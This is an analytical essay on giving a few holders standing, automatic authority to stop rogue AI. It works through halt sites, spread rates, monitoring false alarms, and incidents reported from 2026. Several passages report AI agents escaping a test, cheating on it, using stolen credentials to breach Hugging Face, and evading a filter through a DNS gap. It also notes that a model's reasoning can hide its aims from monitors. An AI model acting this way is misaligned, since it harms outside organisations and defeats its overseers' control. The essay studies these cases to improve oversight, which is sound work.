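# Concentrated authority for machine-speed defense against rogue AI

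## What has to be stopped, and where it can be stopped

Concentrated authority for machine-speed defense is a proposal for stopping rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and its operator, whether or not it copies itself. A few cloud providers, network operators or governments would hold advance permission to shut down computers and accounts, and their software would do so as soon as it detected a preset condition. The reasoning is that a rogue AI could act at many sites at once, and faster than people can confer.

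The core of such a system is a model, today usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (processors and servers) can run the model, and many copies can run at the same time.

An agent is a program that uses a model to take actions through tools, accounts and networks. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by this direct access to code, file systems, browsers and outside services. He also distinguishes the model from the program around it, which engineers call the harness. When a model is told to send an email, it only produces a request. The harness holds the login for the email account and sends the message. So a model's written refusal to shut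 down has no effect until the harness executes something. The harness is conventional software, and someone can halt it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection that they control.

A stop is any measure that halts or limits a running AI system, from suspending one account to closing a data center. The holder is the person, company or public body with the authority to impose a stop.

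### Whose machines the system is using

An agent is easiest to stop when it misbehaves on its developer's own servers, because the developer runs both the model and the program and can end both. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told USA Today that a stop confined to one building or data center "could be trivially easy" and could be done by pulling a plug, cutting the power or blocking internet access.

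An agent is harder to stop when it acts on outside systems while its model still runs at the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The victim of such an attack can defend its own machines but cannot switch off the agent. The developer can, but may not know about the attack. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its side without knowing where it came from.

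Whoever runs the agent's program can also intervene. On 28 July 2026, the security team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. AISI had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. The traffic was leaving its own systems, so it did not first have to find the source on someone else's network.

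An AI system is hardest to stop when independent copies run on machines that the developer does not control. A thief may have taken the weights, the system may have copied them out itself, or the developer may have published them. The developer's off switch does not affect these copies. An opinion article in Gulf News warns businesses that a provider's control over its own service does not automatically cover versions that others operate, and argues that any promise of a shutdown should state its limits.

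### Six sites for a halt

Perez lists six sites where someone can halt a running agent. He calls the list schematic and does not claim it is complete. The "deployer" in the table is the organization that puts the agent to work, often a different firm from the one that trained the model.

| Site | Who typically controls it | What a halt achieves | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | The model generates no further output | Other systems may still carry out instructions already issued |
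| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent loses a tool | The program may retry, substitute another tool or take another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | This running program ends | Someone or something can start the program elsewhere; the model still serves everyone else |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
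| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | The operator loses access to processors | Export controls govern who acquires chips, so chips already in place keep working |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | The local equipment goes dark | Effects on outside systems remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

The first and fourth sites differ little, since the model provider usually controls both and a halt at either leaves the program running. The distinction between the model and the program matters much more. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the model is like an actor in a stage play. If one actor drops out, the program, or harness, can bring in an understudy. A program that loses its connection to OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, then to a private cloud model, then to a model from abroad. Nguyen says a harness is 20 to 30 lines of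 code, which can sit anywhere on the internet and often runs on several computers. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop.

That may be right about guarantees, but a stop can be useful without being guaranteed. Every substitute needs either an account with a provider or a machine that can run the weights, and someone can refuse service at either point. But the refusals have to keep pace with the substitutions. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the accountancy body for England and Wales, reports that agents in AISI's testing considered creating new accounts to continue their work. If they had done so, closing one account would not have been enough to stop them.

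Control at the processors is mostly still at the planning stage. Perez describes proposals for chips that would run only while they held a license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Unlike ordinary chips, these would stop unless someone acted to keep them running. How well this worked would depend on who decided whether to renew and on what evidence. Cutting the power is already possible, but Vermeer points out that shutting off a data center stops all activity in it, including that of paying customers.

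The July incident revealed a seventh site, which Perez notes is missing from his list. OpenAI's agents had communicated through a shared repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Cutting that channel would have been another way to interfere with the group. More sites will presumably appear as people connect agents in new ways.

None of these halts reverses what an agent has already done, such as sending messages, placing orders, making payments, adding calendar entries or changing a database. Perez includes changes inside the deployer's own systems. The Gulf News article gives the example of an agent that has passed a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and staff must find out whether it is pending, complete or still possible to block. A faster stop therefore reduces the harm still to come, but repairing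 harm already done is separate work that a faster stop does not speed up.

Independent copies change who controls each site. Whoever runs a copy takes the model provider's place at the first and fourth sites. If the copy runs on rented servers, the cloud operator can still shut those servers down. If it runs on a privately owned machine, the owner can unplug it, but outsiders can act only through the network connection, the electricity supply and perhaps one day the chip. A holder's coverage is the share of the machines a rogue AI could use on which that holder can enforce a stop. A developer's coverage is close to complete while the agent stays on the developer's own servers, but may be close to nothing once independent copies are running.

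### What the UK's cyber agency advises

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on emergency controls for agents in a blog post on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI systems. The agency says formal guidance will replace it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organizations should make sure they can halt autonomous activity immediately, including by restricting the agent's network access and its communications with model infrastructure when necessary. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports the agency's advice that an operator should always be able to "pull the plug".

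Cutting the network stops the program from reaching outside tools and services, and cutting its link to the model stops it from getting further instructions. Doing both covers some of the gaps in the table, because the operator does not have to rely on ending the agent's process and hoping that no other process takes over.

Much of the NCSC's remaining advice prepares operators for that moment. It recommends separating, where possible, the machines that execute the agent, the supporting infrastructure and the services that run the model. It also advises refusing connections by default and opening them only for a listed purpose. Each agent should have its own identity, rather than a shared login, and short-lived credentials limited to its task, so that an operator can cut it off without locking out anyone else. The NCSC warns against relying only on safeguards inside the model, since an agent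 may find weaknesses in the controls around it and escape.

CIR Magazine's *NCSC* report adds that the agency wants actions to be attributable to a particular system or user. According to Professional Security, third parties should also be able to identify easily whose agent is communicating with them. That would help when the victim and the operator don't know each other, but far less with independent copies, whose operators may have strong reasons to hide. The NCSC asks each organization that builds or runs agents to be able to stop its own.

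### The argument for a few holders with automatic powers

The proposal for concentrated authority goes much further than that, and its argument has four lines:

1. Delay is costly, because a rogue AI does more harm the longer it runs.
2. Case-by-case permission is too slow to prevent that harm.
3. Only a few holders can stop enough sites together.
4. So a few holders should have standing, automatic authority to stop.

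Standing authority is permission, granted before an incident, to order or carry out a stop without further approval. In an automatic stop, software acts when a preset condition occurs, and humans review the action only afterwards.

The fourth line combines several conclusions that do not all rest on the same premise. If asking permission takes too long, somebody should have standing authority, but it could be the technician nearest the machine. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx, commenting on the NCSC advice in Professional Security, wants someone at the deploying organization to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting", which would provide standing authority without concentrating it. The case for automatic stops also depends on the claim that a person who already has the authority would still act too late. The case for limiting authority to a few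 holders rests on the third line alone.

Speed, automation and concentration are separate properties of a stop. Speed is measured by response time, the time from the first harmful act to an effective stop, which includes detection, decision and execution. Automation refers to who or what makes the decision. Automating the decision can make it almost instant, but the response will still be slow if detection is slow. AISI's figure of roughly one hour, for example, starts at discovery and excludes the time the agents had been active before then. Concentration depends on how few holders have the authority and how many machines it covers.

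Chemical plants have long had automatic stops whose authority extends no further than the plant. Perez describes how sensors measure a condition such as pressure, and when it crosses a threshold, control logic closes valves and brings the plant to a defined safe state. A company could similarly have its own network equipment disconnect any agent whose outgoing traffic exceeds a limit.

An emergency stop can be slow even when nobody needs permission to use it. Anyone present may press an escalator's emergency button, but at Davis station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. People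 had the same authority to stop it both times, so something else must have shortened the delay, quite possibly the campaign.

Concentrated authority can also be slow. Perez notes that US workplace safety inspectors have no power to shut a plant themselves, even when they see workers in imminent danger. Only the Secretary of Labor, one official for the whole country, can seek a shutdown under workplace safety law, and the Secretary has to ask a federal court for it. Removing the court would remove one delay, but Perez finds that a single authority with power over all six sites would still have to maintain a channel to each of them, put the interventions in order and verify that every one had taken effect. Vermeer writes that whoever pulls a kill switch should do it quickly and be fairly sure that it is necessary, and he thinks both are harder for government personnel than for the model's operator.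 A national body with a switch for every site could therefore respond later than a deployer who sees the problem on its own server and disconnects it.

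## What a delay costs

The argument's first line, that delay is costly, is hard to dispute as it stands. How costly is less obvious. Suppose that copies of a rogue AI are spreading and that their number doubles every T hours. A delay of D hours then multiplies the number of copies by

2^(D/T)

If the number of copies doubles every six hours, a 48-hour delay allows eight doublings, and defenders face 256 times as many copies. A one-hour delay leaves them facing 1.12 times as many. If the number doubles only every ten days, a 48-hour delay means 1.15 times as many copies, and a one-hour delay adds about 0.3 percent. The case for machine speed therefore depends on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time (D/T), not on the length of the delay alone.

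The formula gives the number of copies, but harm can build up even when that number barely grows. Suppose each copy does harm at a steady rate. With no growth, a 48-hour delay allows 2 days' worth of harm for every copy that existed at the start. At the ten-day doubling time it allows about 2.1 days' worth, and at the six-hour doubling time it allows 92 days' worth.

The formula also assumes there is always room for another copy. In practice, growth slows as the system runs out of machines it can use, and once none are left, a longer delay adds no copies.

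### The Slammer worm

The computer worm Slammer, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. At that rate, one infected machine would become 7,500, a tenth of the known total, in under two minutes.

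Many sites were filtering out the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. Conditions for filtering were nearly ideal because the traffic was easy to recognize, existing equipment could block it, and few critical services used the same channel. The filters relieved the overloaded networks but did nothing to limit the spread, Moore and colleagues found, because the worm had infected almost every susceptible machine long before the first filter went up. Installing the filters ten hours later would have left the same number of machines infected.

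Both papers conclude that defenses against worms this fast have to be automatic, and for Slammer it is hard to see an alternative. Even an official with power over every network in the world, woken five minutes into the outbreak and deciding immediately, would probably have been too late.

Slammer was an extreme case, though. The Code Red worm of 2001 infected more than 359,000 machines, with the number of infections doubling about every 37 minutes. At that rate, an hour's delay roughly triples the number of infections, while a ten-minute delay adds about a fifth. Someone who was awake and had the authority to act could have made a real difference.

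### Why a large model would spread more slowly

Slammer spread quickly because the whole program was only 376 bytes. It fit into a single network packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Over a 100-megabit connection, one machine could in principle send more than 30,000 of these packets a second.

A large language model is too big to travel like that. For example, a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each fills a terabyte, about 2.7 billion times the size of Slammer, and would take 22 hours to send over the same 100-megabit connection. At 10 gigabits per second the transfer would take 13 minutes, so the size of the weights would not hold back the spread between well-connected data centers for long.

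Processors are probably the tighter limit. Slammer could run on any database server with the flaw, but a large model needs specialized processors with enough memory to hold its weights. There are far fewer of those, and many are already busy with paying work. Renting them takes an account and money.

A copy's earnings alone can determine the doubling time. Suppose a copy costs $10 an hour to run and starting another takes a $240 deposit. A copy that earns $11 an hour saves $1 an hour and can start a second copy after ten days. A copy that earns $50 an hour can do so after six hours. These prices are invented, but they produce both of the doubling times used above.

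Theft would break this pattern, because a stolen cloud account with a high spending limit might support many copies at once until the provider or the account's owner noticed. There is some evidence that current agents can get into other people's accounts. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI says its agents found login credentials that people had accidentally exposed on the internet and used them to enter other companies' services. The agents used one such account as a storage and staging area. They did not rent processors to run copies of their own model, which would have been considerably harder to do and to hide.

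Six hours and ten days are only rough estimates of T. A system might spread faster by using a smaller, less capable model, which needs less memory and money. A rogue AI could also leave its weights where they are and write a conventional worm. Moore and colleagues warned that techniques exist to make any worm with a reasonably small payload about as fast as Slammer. The doubling time would then be the worm's, and the case for automatic defense would be as strong as it was in 2003. But the useful defense would be a filter on the worm's traffic, which network operators can install without any power over AI developers or data centers.

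### The Hugging Face incident

Even when the doubling time is known, the response time, D, has to be estimated separately. It has three parts. Detection lasts from the first harmful act until a person or software recognizes it, decision from then until a stop begins, and execution from then until the stop has taken effect. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is documented well enough to determine most of these times for both Hugging Face and OpenAI.

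The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI, they tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on a shared message board. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) gives the number of agents as about 1,200. Within four hours, they had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it.

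The times below are in UTC, and most come from OpenAI. The time the attack ended comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes what Hugging Face released on 27 July.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful act | 11 July, 04:38: agents extract data from a production server | 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the open internet |
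| Detection | Probably 13 July | 19 July, 12:03: a monitoring tool raises an alert |
| Stop begins | 13 July | 19 July, 17:37: staff start ending the test runs |
| Stop takes effect | 13 July, 14:14: last recorded action, after staff cut network access | 20 July for new runs of the test; 29 July for the last version of the model that staff found running |

The date Hugging Face detected the attack is inferred from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which was published on Thursday 16 July, placed the detection "earlier this week" and described an attacker moving through its systems over a weekend. If Hugging Face detected the attack on Monday 13 July, detection took at least 43 of the 58 hours between the breach and the last recorded action. According to noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. Hugging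 Face did not need anyone's permission to cut its own network access. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Working out what had happened was also slow at first because the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The requests contained real attack code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, and ran it on its own servers. It estimates that the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

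OpenAI took much longer to find out. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July concerned suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and nobody yet linked it to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By then, OpenAI's test runs had continued for a full week after Hugging Face ended the intrusion.

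A week without a known culprit could also force governments to respond to an international crisis before anyone knew whether the attack behind it was deliberate. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the Hugging Face attack would have been such a crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out.

The growth formula fits this incident badly, because the agents were not multiplying and their activity rose and fell. noze gives 3,779 actions for 9 July, 1,135 for the 10th, 7,677 for the 11th, 3,892 for the 12th and 1,130 for the 13th. That averages fewer than three actions a minute, whereas a single machine infected with Slammer could send thousands of packets a second. The damage came in jumps. At 22:43 on 11 July, one stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters, so an hour's delay around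 then did far more harm than an hour's delay on 10 July. According to the account that Schneier quotes, the agents opened only five datasets of customer content, all apparently related to the test.

### How much time more authority would have saved

OpenAI first moved to stop the agents 281 hours after their first contact with the open internet on 8 July. Detection took 276 of those hours. If the staff on duty had held unlimited authority and used it the moment the alert arrived, they would have saved five and a half hours, or 2 percent of the total. Part of that time was spent finding out what the alert meant, which authority does not speed up.

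In the hours between the alert and the first move to stop the runs, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Stopping the runs immediately would have prevented that.

Carrying out the shutdown was also slow, even though OpenAI controlled the systems. Staff began ending test runs on the evening of 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. They reported the related models shut down on 23 July, ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests by type across the whole company, which a law granting the power to stop would not have supplied.

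Detection worked in the earlier alarms, but it did not keep the agents contained. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the shared software repository as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July the agents overloaded the repository. Staff took it offline that day, then let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. The agents were on the open internet just after midnight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

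The on-call team in June looked at the evidence and judged the run safe enough to continue. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the team was waiting for permission, so giving it wider authority would presumably have led to the same result. An automatic stop triggered by network scanning would have ended the run, but it would also have ended any harmless run that set off the same alarm.

OpenAI's main remedy is earlier detection. It has expanded the use of software that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI claims that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face if it had been running in July. That is plausible, since the agents first gained internet access more than three days before the breach, but OpenAI was assessing its own product on a case it had already studied closely. The outside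 review offers limited reassurance about the response as a whole because it leaves out the alert of 19 July and everything after it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

If the claim is right, a day's warning would have given people with ordinary authority plenty of time to meet, argue about it and end the test. But they would still have had to take the warning more seriously than the on-call team took the alert of 27 June.

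The same delays would have different effects if a rogue AI were copying itself. At a six-hour doubling time, 276 hours of undetected growth allows 46 doublings, enough to fill every machine the AI could use. Saving five and a half hours at the end would then prevent no copies. At a ten-day doubling time, the number of copies would a little more than double in 276 hours, and another five and a half hours would add less than 2 percent. In both cases, standing authority would help little while detection takes eleven days.

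Faster decisions matter more as detection improves. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something, and expects them to pause any activity they cannot clear within another 30. If an alert came half an hour after the first harmful act and the decision still took five and a half hours, the decision would account for more than 90 percent of the six hours before a stop began. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, it would nearly double during the decision alone.

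## Acting without asking first

The second line of the argument is that asking permission case by case is too slow. If that is true, it rules out only one way of authorizing a stop. Three others remain, and they differ in how much people decide before an incident and in what happens if nobody decides in time.

| Grade of authority | What people settle beforehand | What a person decides during the incident | If nobody decides in time |
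|---|---|---|---|
| Order for each case | Which official or court can order a stop | The official decides whether to stop, and the operator waits for the order | The system keeps running |
| Standing authority | Who may stop what | The person on duty decides whether to stop, and acts at once | The system keeps running |
| Default stop | Which alarms count, and how long staff have to check them | The person on duty decides only whether the alarm is false | The system stops |
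| Automatic stop | The exact condition and the extent of the stop | Nothing; people review the stop afterwards | The system stops |

Suppose that an order takes a day to obtain, a default stop takes an hour and an automatic stop takes 35 seconds. If the number of copies doubles every six hours, it grows 16-fold in a day, by 12 percent in an hour and by 0.1 percent in 35 seconds. Nearly all of the gain comes from not having to ask for permission, and removing the person adds very little. If the copies instead doubled every 8.5 seconds, as Slammer did, one copy would become 17 before even the automatic stop took effect.

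People with standing authority can act reasonably quickly. According to OpenAI, AISI contained its agents within about an hour in July by stopping the tests and isolating the machines. But the person on duty may look at the evidence and let the system run, as OpenAI's on-call team did on 27 June. A default stop makes it harder to let the system run, because activity pauses unless someone shows within a set time that the alarm is false.

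### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes the steps:

1. Classifiers, which are detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, run on every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces.
2. When a classifier picks up a possible problem, automated investigators that use more compute examine it. They go through the agent's tool use, whatever written reasoning is available and the full sequence of activity, looking for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.
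3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up the activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The team that reviewed the June alarm thought the run could safely go on. Because of the word "conclusively" in the August rule, that opinion would not have been enough under it. The team would have had to prove the alarm false, which was impossible because the alarm was correct.

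Neither half-hour includes the time the agent was active before the monitoring system noticed it. In the August version, people also had to pause the run themselves. If nobody answered the page, the run would continue, just as it would under ordinary standing authority. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company is writing clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

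The monitoring is mandatory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). For Astra, a newer model that might have critical cyber capabilities, it covers all tool use. Before July, OpenAI had monitored many of its training runs, but not the tests that led to the attack.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model to produce output. A job that uses 1,000 processor-hours would need roughly 200 more for monitoring, even if no alarm sounded. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass the cost on to customers and did not say what share of its total compute it monitors.

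Much of this depends on reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers, including some at the rival developer Anthropic, have found that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

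OpenAI's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses to milder problems. In a letter of 2 September, it told two members of Congress that its engineers were building automated shutdown but that people still carried out the pauses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

### The stop that failed in September

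On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model was taking a search test without internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that after the model's searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but a filter blocked the request. It then reached the chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It tested the chatbot with a simple question about France, then sent 18 more requests for help with its task.

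OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI had an automatic stop in place for the run by then, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was severe enough for the August rule to apply, the run continued for about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

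NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have taken the lack of an automatic stop to mean that the run was acceptable. If so, adding the automatic stop made staff slower to act. A rule could guard against this by requiring staff to stop the run themselves whenever a severe alert arrives and the software has not already stopped it.

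Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says OpenAI later found more agents that had reached outside services through DNS, and that the monitoring had underrated the severity of some of these cases. Some agents' failure to get the information they were looking for was treated as evidence that they had not got out, even though their requests had reached outside services.

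In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a faster way to carry out a stop. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, every research job receives an identification number, which the servers running the models check with Control Room before they produce output. When a researcher or the monitoring system cancels a job, the servers begin refusing its requests within 35 seconds. OpenAI attributes the delay to the servers' use of stored permissions to cope with heavy traffic. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests, which makes a missed stop less likely but an outage more likely.

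CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's program may keep running after a stop, but it gets nothing more from the model. The stop therefore works even if the program ignores an order to end. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

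Control Room would have helped in September if the failure was in carrying out the stop. It does not prevent missed or false alarms. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how often Control Room has ended jobs or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

### Why a falling price is an easier trigger

US stock markets have had automatic trading halts since 1988, the year after a severe crash. Under the current rule, trading stops nationwide for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close. A fall of 13 percent triggers another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent closes the markets for the rest of the day. The two shorter halts apply only before 3:25 p.m.

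In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the index fell by 7 percent on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each fall triggered a 15-minute trading halt automatically, so no official had to decide whether it was bad enough. On 16 March the index still closed 12 percent down. The halt didn't hold prices up, but it gave traders time to check their orders and read the news.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the exchanges, had published the proposed thresholds for comment years earlier, in 2011, and approved them in 2012. The "flash crash" of May 2010 had shown that the old threshold of 10 percent was too high. The Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent at its lowest point and recovered much of that within minutes, without a halt. China set its thresholds too low in January 2016. It introduced halts at 5 and 7 percent, which closed its markets early on two of the first four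 trading days, and regulators suspended the scheme.

A trading halt can be unwise, as China's were, but anyone can check from public data whether the index fell by 7 percent. By contrast, software or people have to judge from an AI system's actions and written reasoning whether it is rogue. In June, OpenAI's on-call team had that evidence and still reached the wrong conclusion.

Some triggers for AI can be measured more like a price. The September test was supposed to be offline, so any request that reached an outside server broke the rules, whatever the agent was trying to do. Software can count such requests, but only on routes that someone has thought to watch. Regulators also have a century of daily prices to help them choose a threshold, while the record of rogue AI incidents is short and each incident has been different.

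OpenAI wrote its August rule within weeks of the attack and announced it once it was in use. That seems acceptable for a company stopping its own tests. A holder who could automatically stop other people's systems would find it harder to justify a rule those people had never seen or had a chance to dispute.

### How many alarms would be false

When dangerous behavior is rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is very accurate. Suppose that a provider runs a million sessions a day and that one of them is truly dangerous. The monitor detects 95 percent of dangerous sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.01 percent of harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the false alarm rate is a demanding one. On an average day the monitor raises

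1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms

999,999 × 0.0001 ≈ 100 false alarms

The probability p that an alarm is true is therefore 0.95/(0.95 + 100), or about 0.9 percent. If the provider stopped a session at every alarm, it would stop about 105 harmless sessions for each dangerous one.

Catching more dangerous sessions would barely change this. Even if the monitor caught every one, only 1 percent of its alarms would be correct. Cutting false alarms by 90 percent would raise p to almost 9 percent.

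The detection rate may be far below 95 percent in practice. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time, so the average detection rate was between 23 and 47 percent. With the other assumptions unchanged, that would mean between 213 and 435 false stops for each true one. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so they may be harder to spot than most real misbehavior.

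The result depends even more on how common the danger is. If one session in a thousand were dangerous, the original monitor would raise 950 true alarms a day and the same 100 false ones, so about 90 percent of its alarms would be true. OpenAI applies its August rule to powerful models using tools in training and tests. Dangerous sessions are probably much more common there than among ordinary customer conversations, so a monitor too unreliable for customer conversations might be good enough for research.

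A second opinion also helps. If a second monitor with the same error rates flagged the same session, and its errors were unrelated to the first monitor's, p would rise from 0.9 percent to about 99 percent. OpenAI's investigators provide a similar second opinion on its classifiers' alarms. But two monitors' errors are seldom unrelated. If both read the same written reasoning, a model that hides its aims there could mislead both.

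### When a stop is worth its cost

Whether to act on such weak evidence depends on what a mistake costs. Let C be the cost of a false stop, and let L be the extra loss from waiting for a person to check an alarm that turns out to be true. Stopping at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. Waiting has an expected cost of pL. Stopping at once is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

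stop if p > C/(C + L)

In the example with one dangerous session in a million, L must exceed about 105 times C.

L is easy to overestimate because it includes only the harm that results from waiting for the check before stopping the AI, which may be a small part of all the harm a rogue AI could do. If the check takes 30 minutes and the number of copies doubles every six hours, waiting produces 6 percent more copies. But if an agent has just stolen credentials from a company's servers, as happened at Hugging Face on 11 July, most of the damage might occur within that half hour.

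The formula is a poor guide to the most extreme cases, because nobody has a good estimate of p for them. If L is the loss from a rogue AI that could kill everyone, p has to be the probability that this particular alarm concerns such a system and that half an hour makes the difference. That probability would be far below 0.9 percent, since most dangerous sessions would involve something like a stolen password. A very large L therefore doesn't mean that any alarm justifies any shutdown.

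In ordinary cases, the extent of the stop matters a great deal. The figures below are again invented. For the wider stops, L includes only the harm that a narrower stop would not prevent while people checked.

| Stop | C | L | p must exceed | Justified by one alarm at 0.9%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one session for 30 minutes | $5 | $10,000 | 0.05% | Yes |
| Close one customer's account for a day | $2,000 | $50,000 | 3.8% | No |
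| Shut down a data center for a day | $10 million | $50 million | 17% | No |

The same alarm justifies automatically pausing the session, but it does not come close to justifying an automatic shutdown of the data center. With about 101 alarms a day, a provider that shut down a data center at each one would order a shutdown about every 14 minutes. A wide automatic stop would need a trigger with far fewer false alarms, or several triggers that rarely fail together. Otherwise a person should decide, because they might notice something the rule's designers did not foresee.

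A short pause also puts that person under much less pressure, because the agent can do nothing during the same 30 minutes it takes to check the alarm. Checking 101 alarms would take about 50 hours of work a day, enough to occupy six or seven people. If the false alarm rate were 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, there would be 10,000 alarms a day and checking them would take more than 600 people, many of whom would presumably start clearing alarms without looking.

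OpenAI already stops some sessions this way. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a long-running session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. For companies that build software on OpenAI's models, monitoring ends the conversation when it finds that an agent may have seriously misread its instructions, and according to OpenAI's help page, nobody can resume it. After a false alarm, the user then loses all the unfinished work instead of a few minutes, so ending a conversation needs better evidence than pausing one. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that an action may be complete before the monitoring flags it. Even a brief pause can do damage if it interrupts an agent halfway through changing a database.

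A stop can also start small and widen as the evidence improves. Axios describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account.

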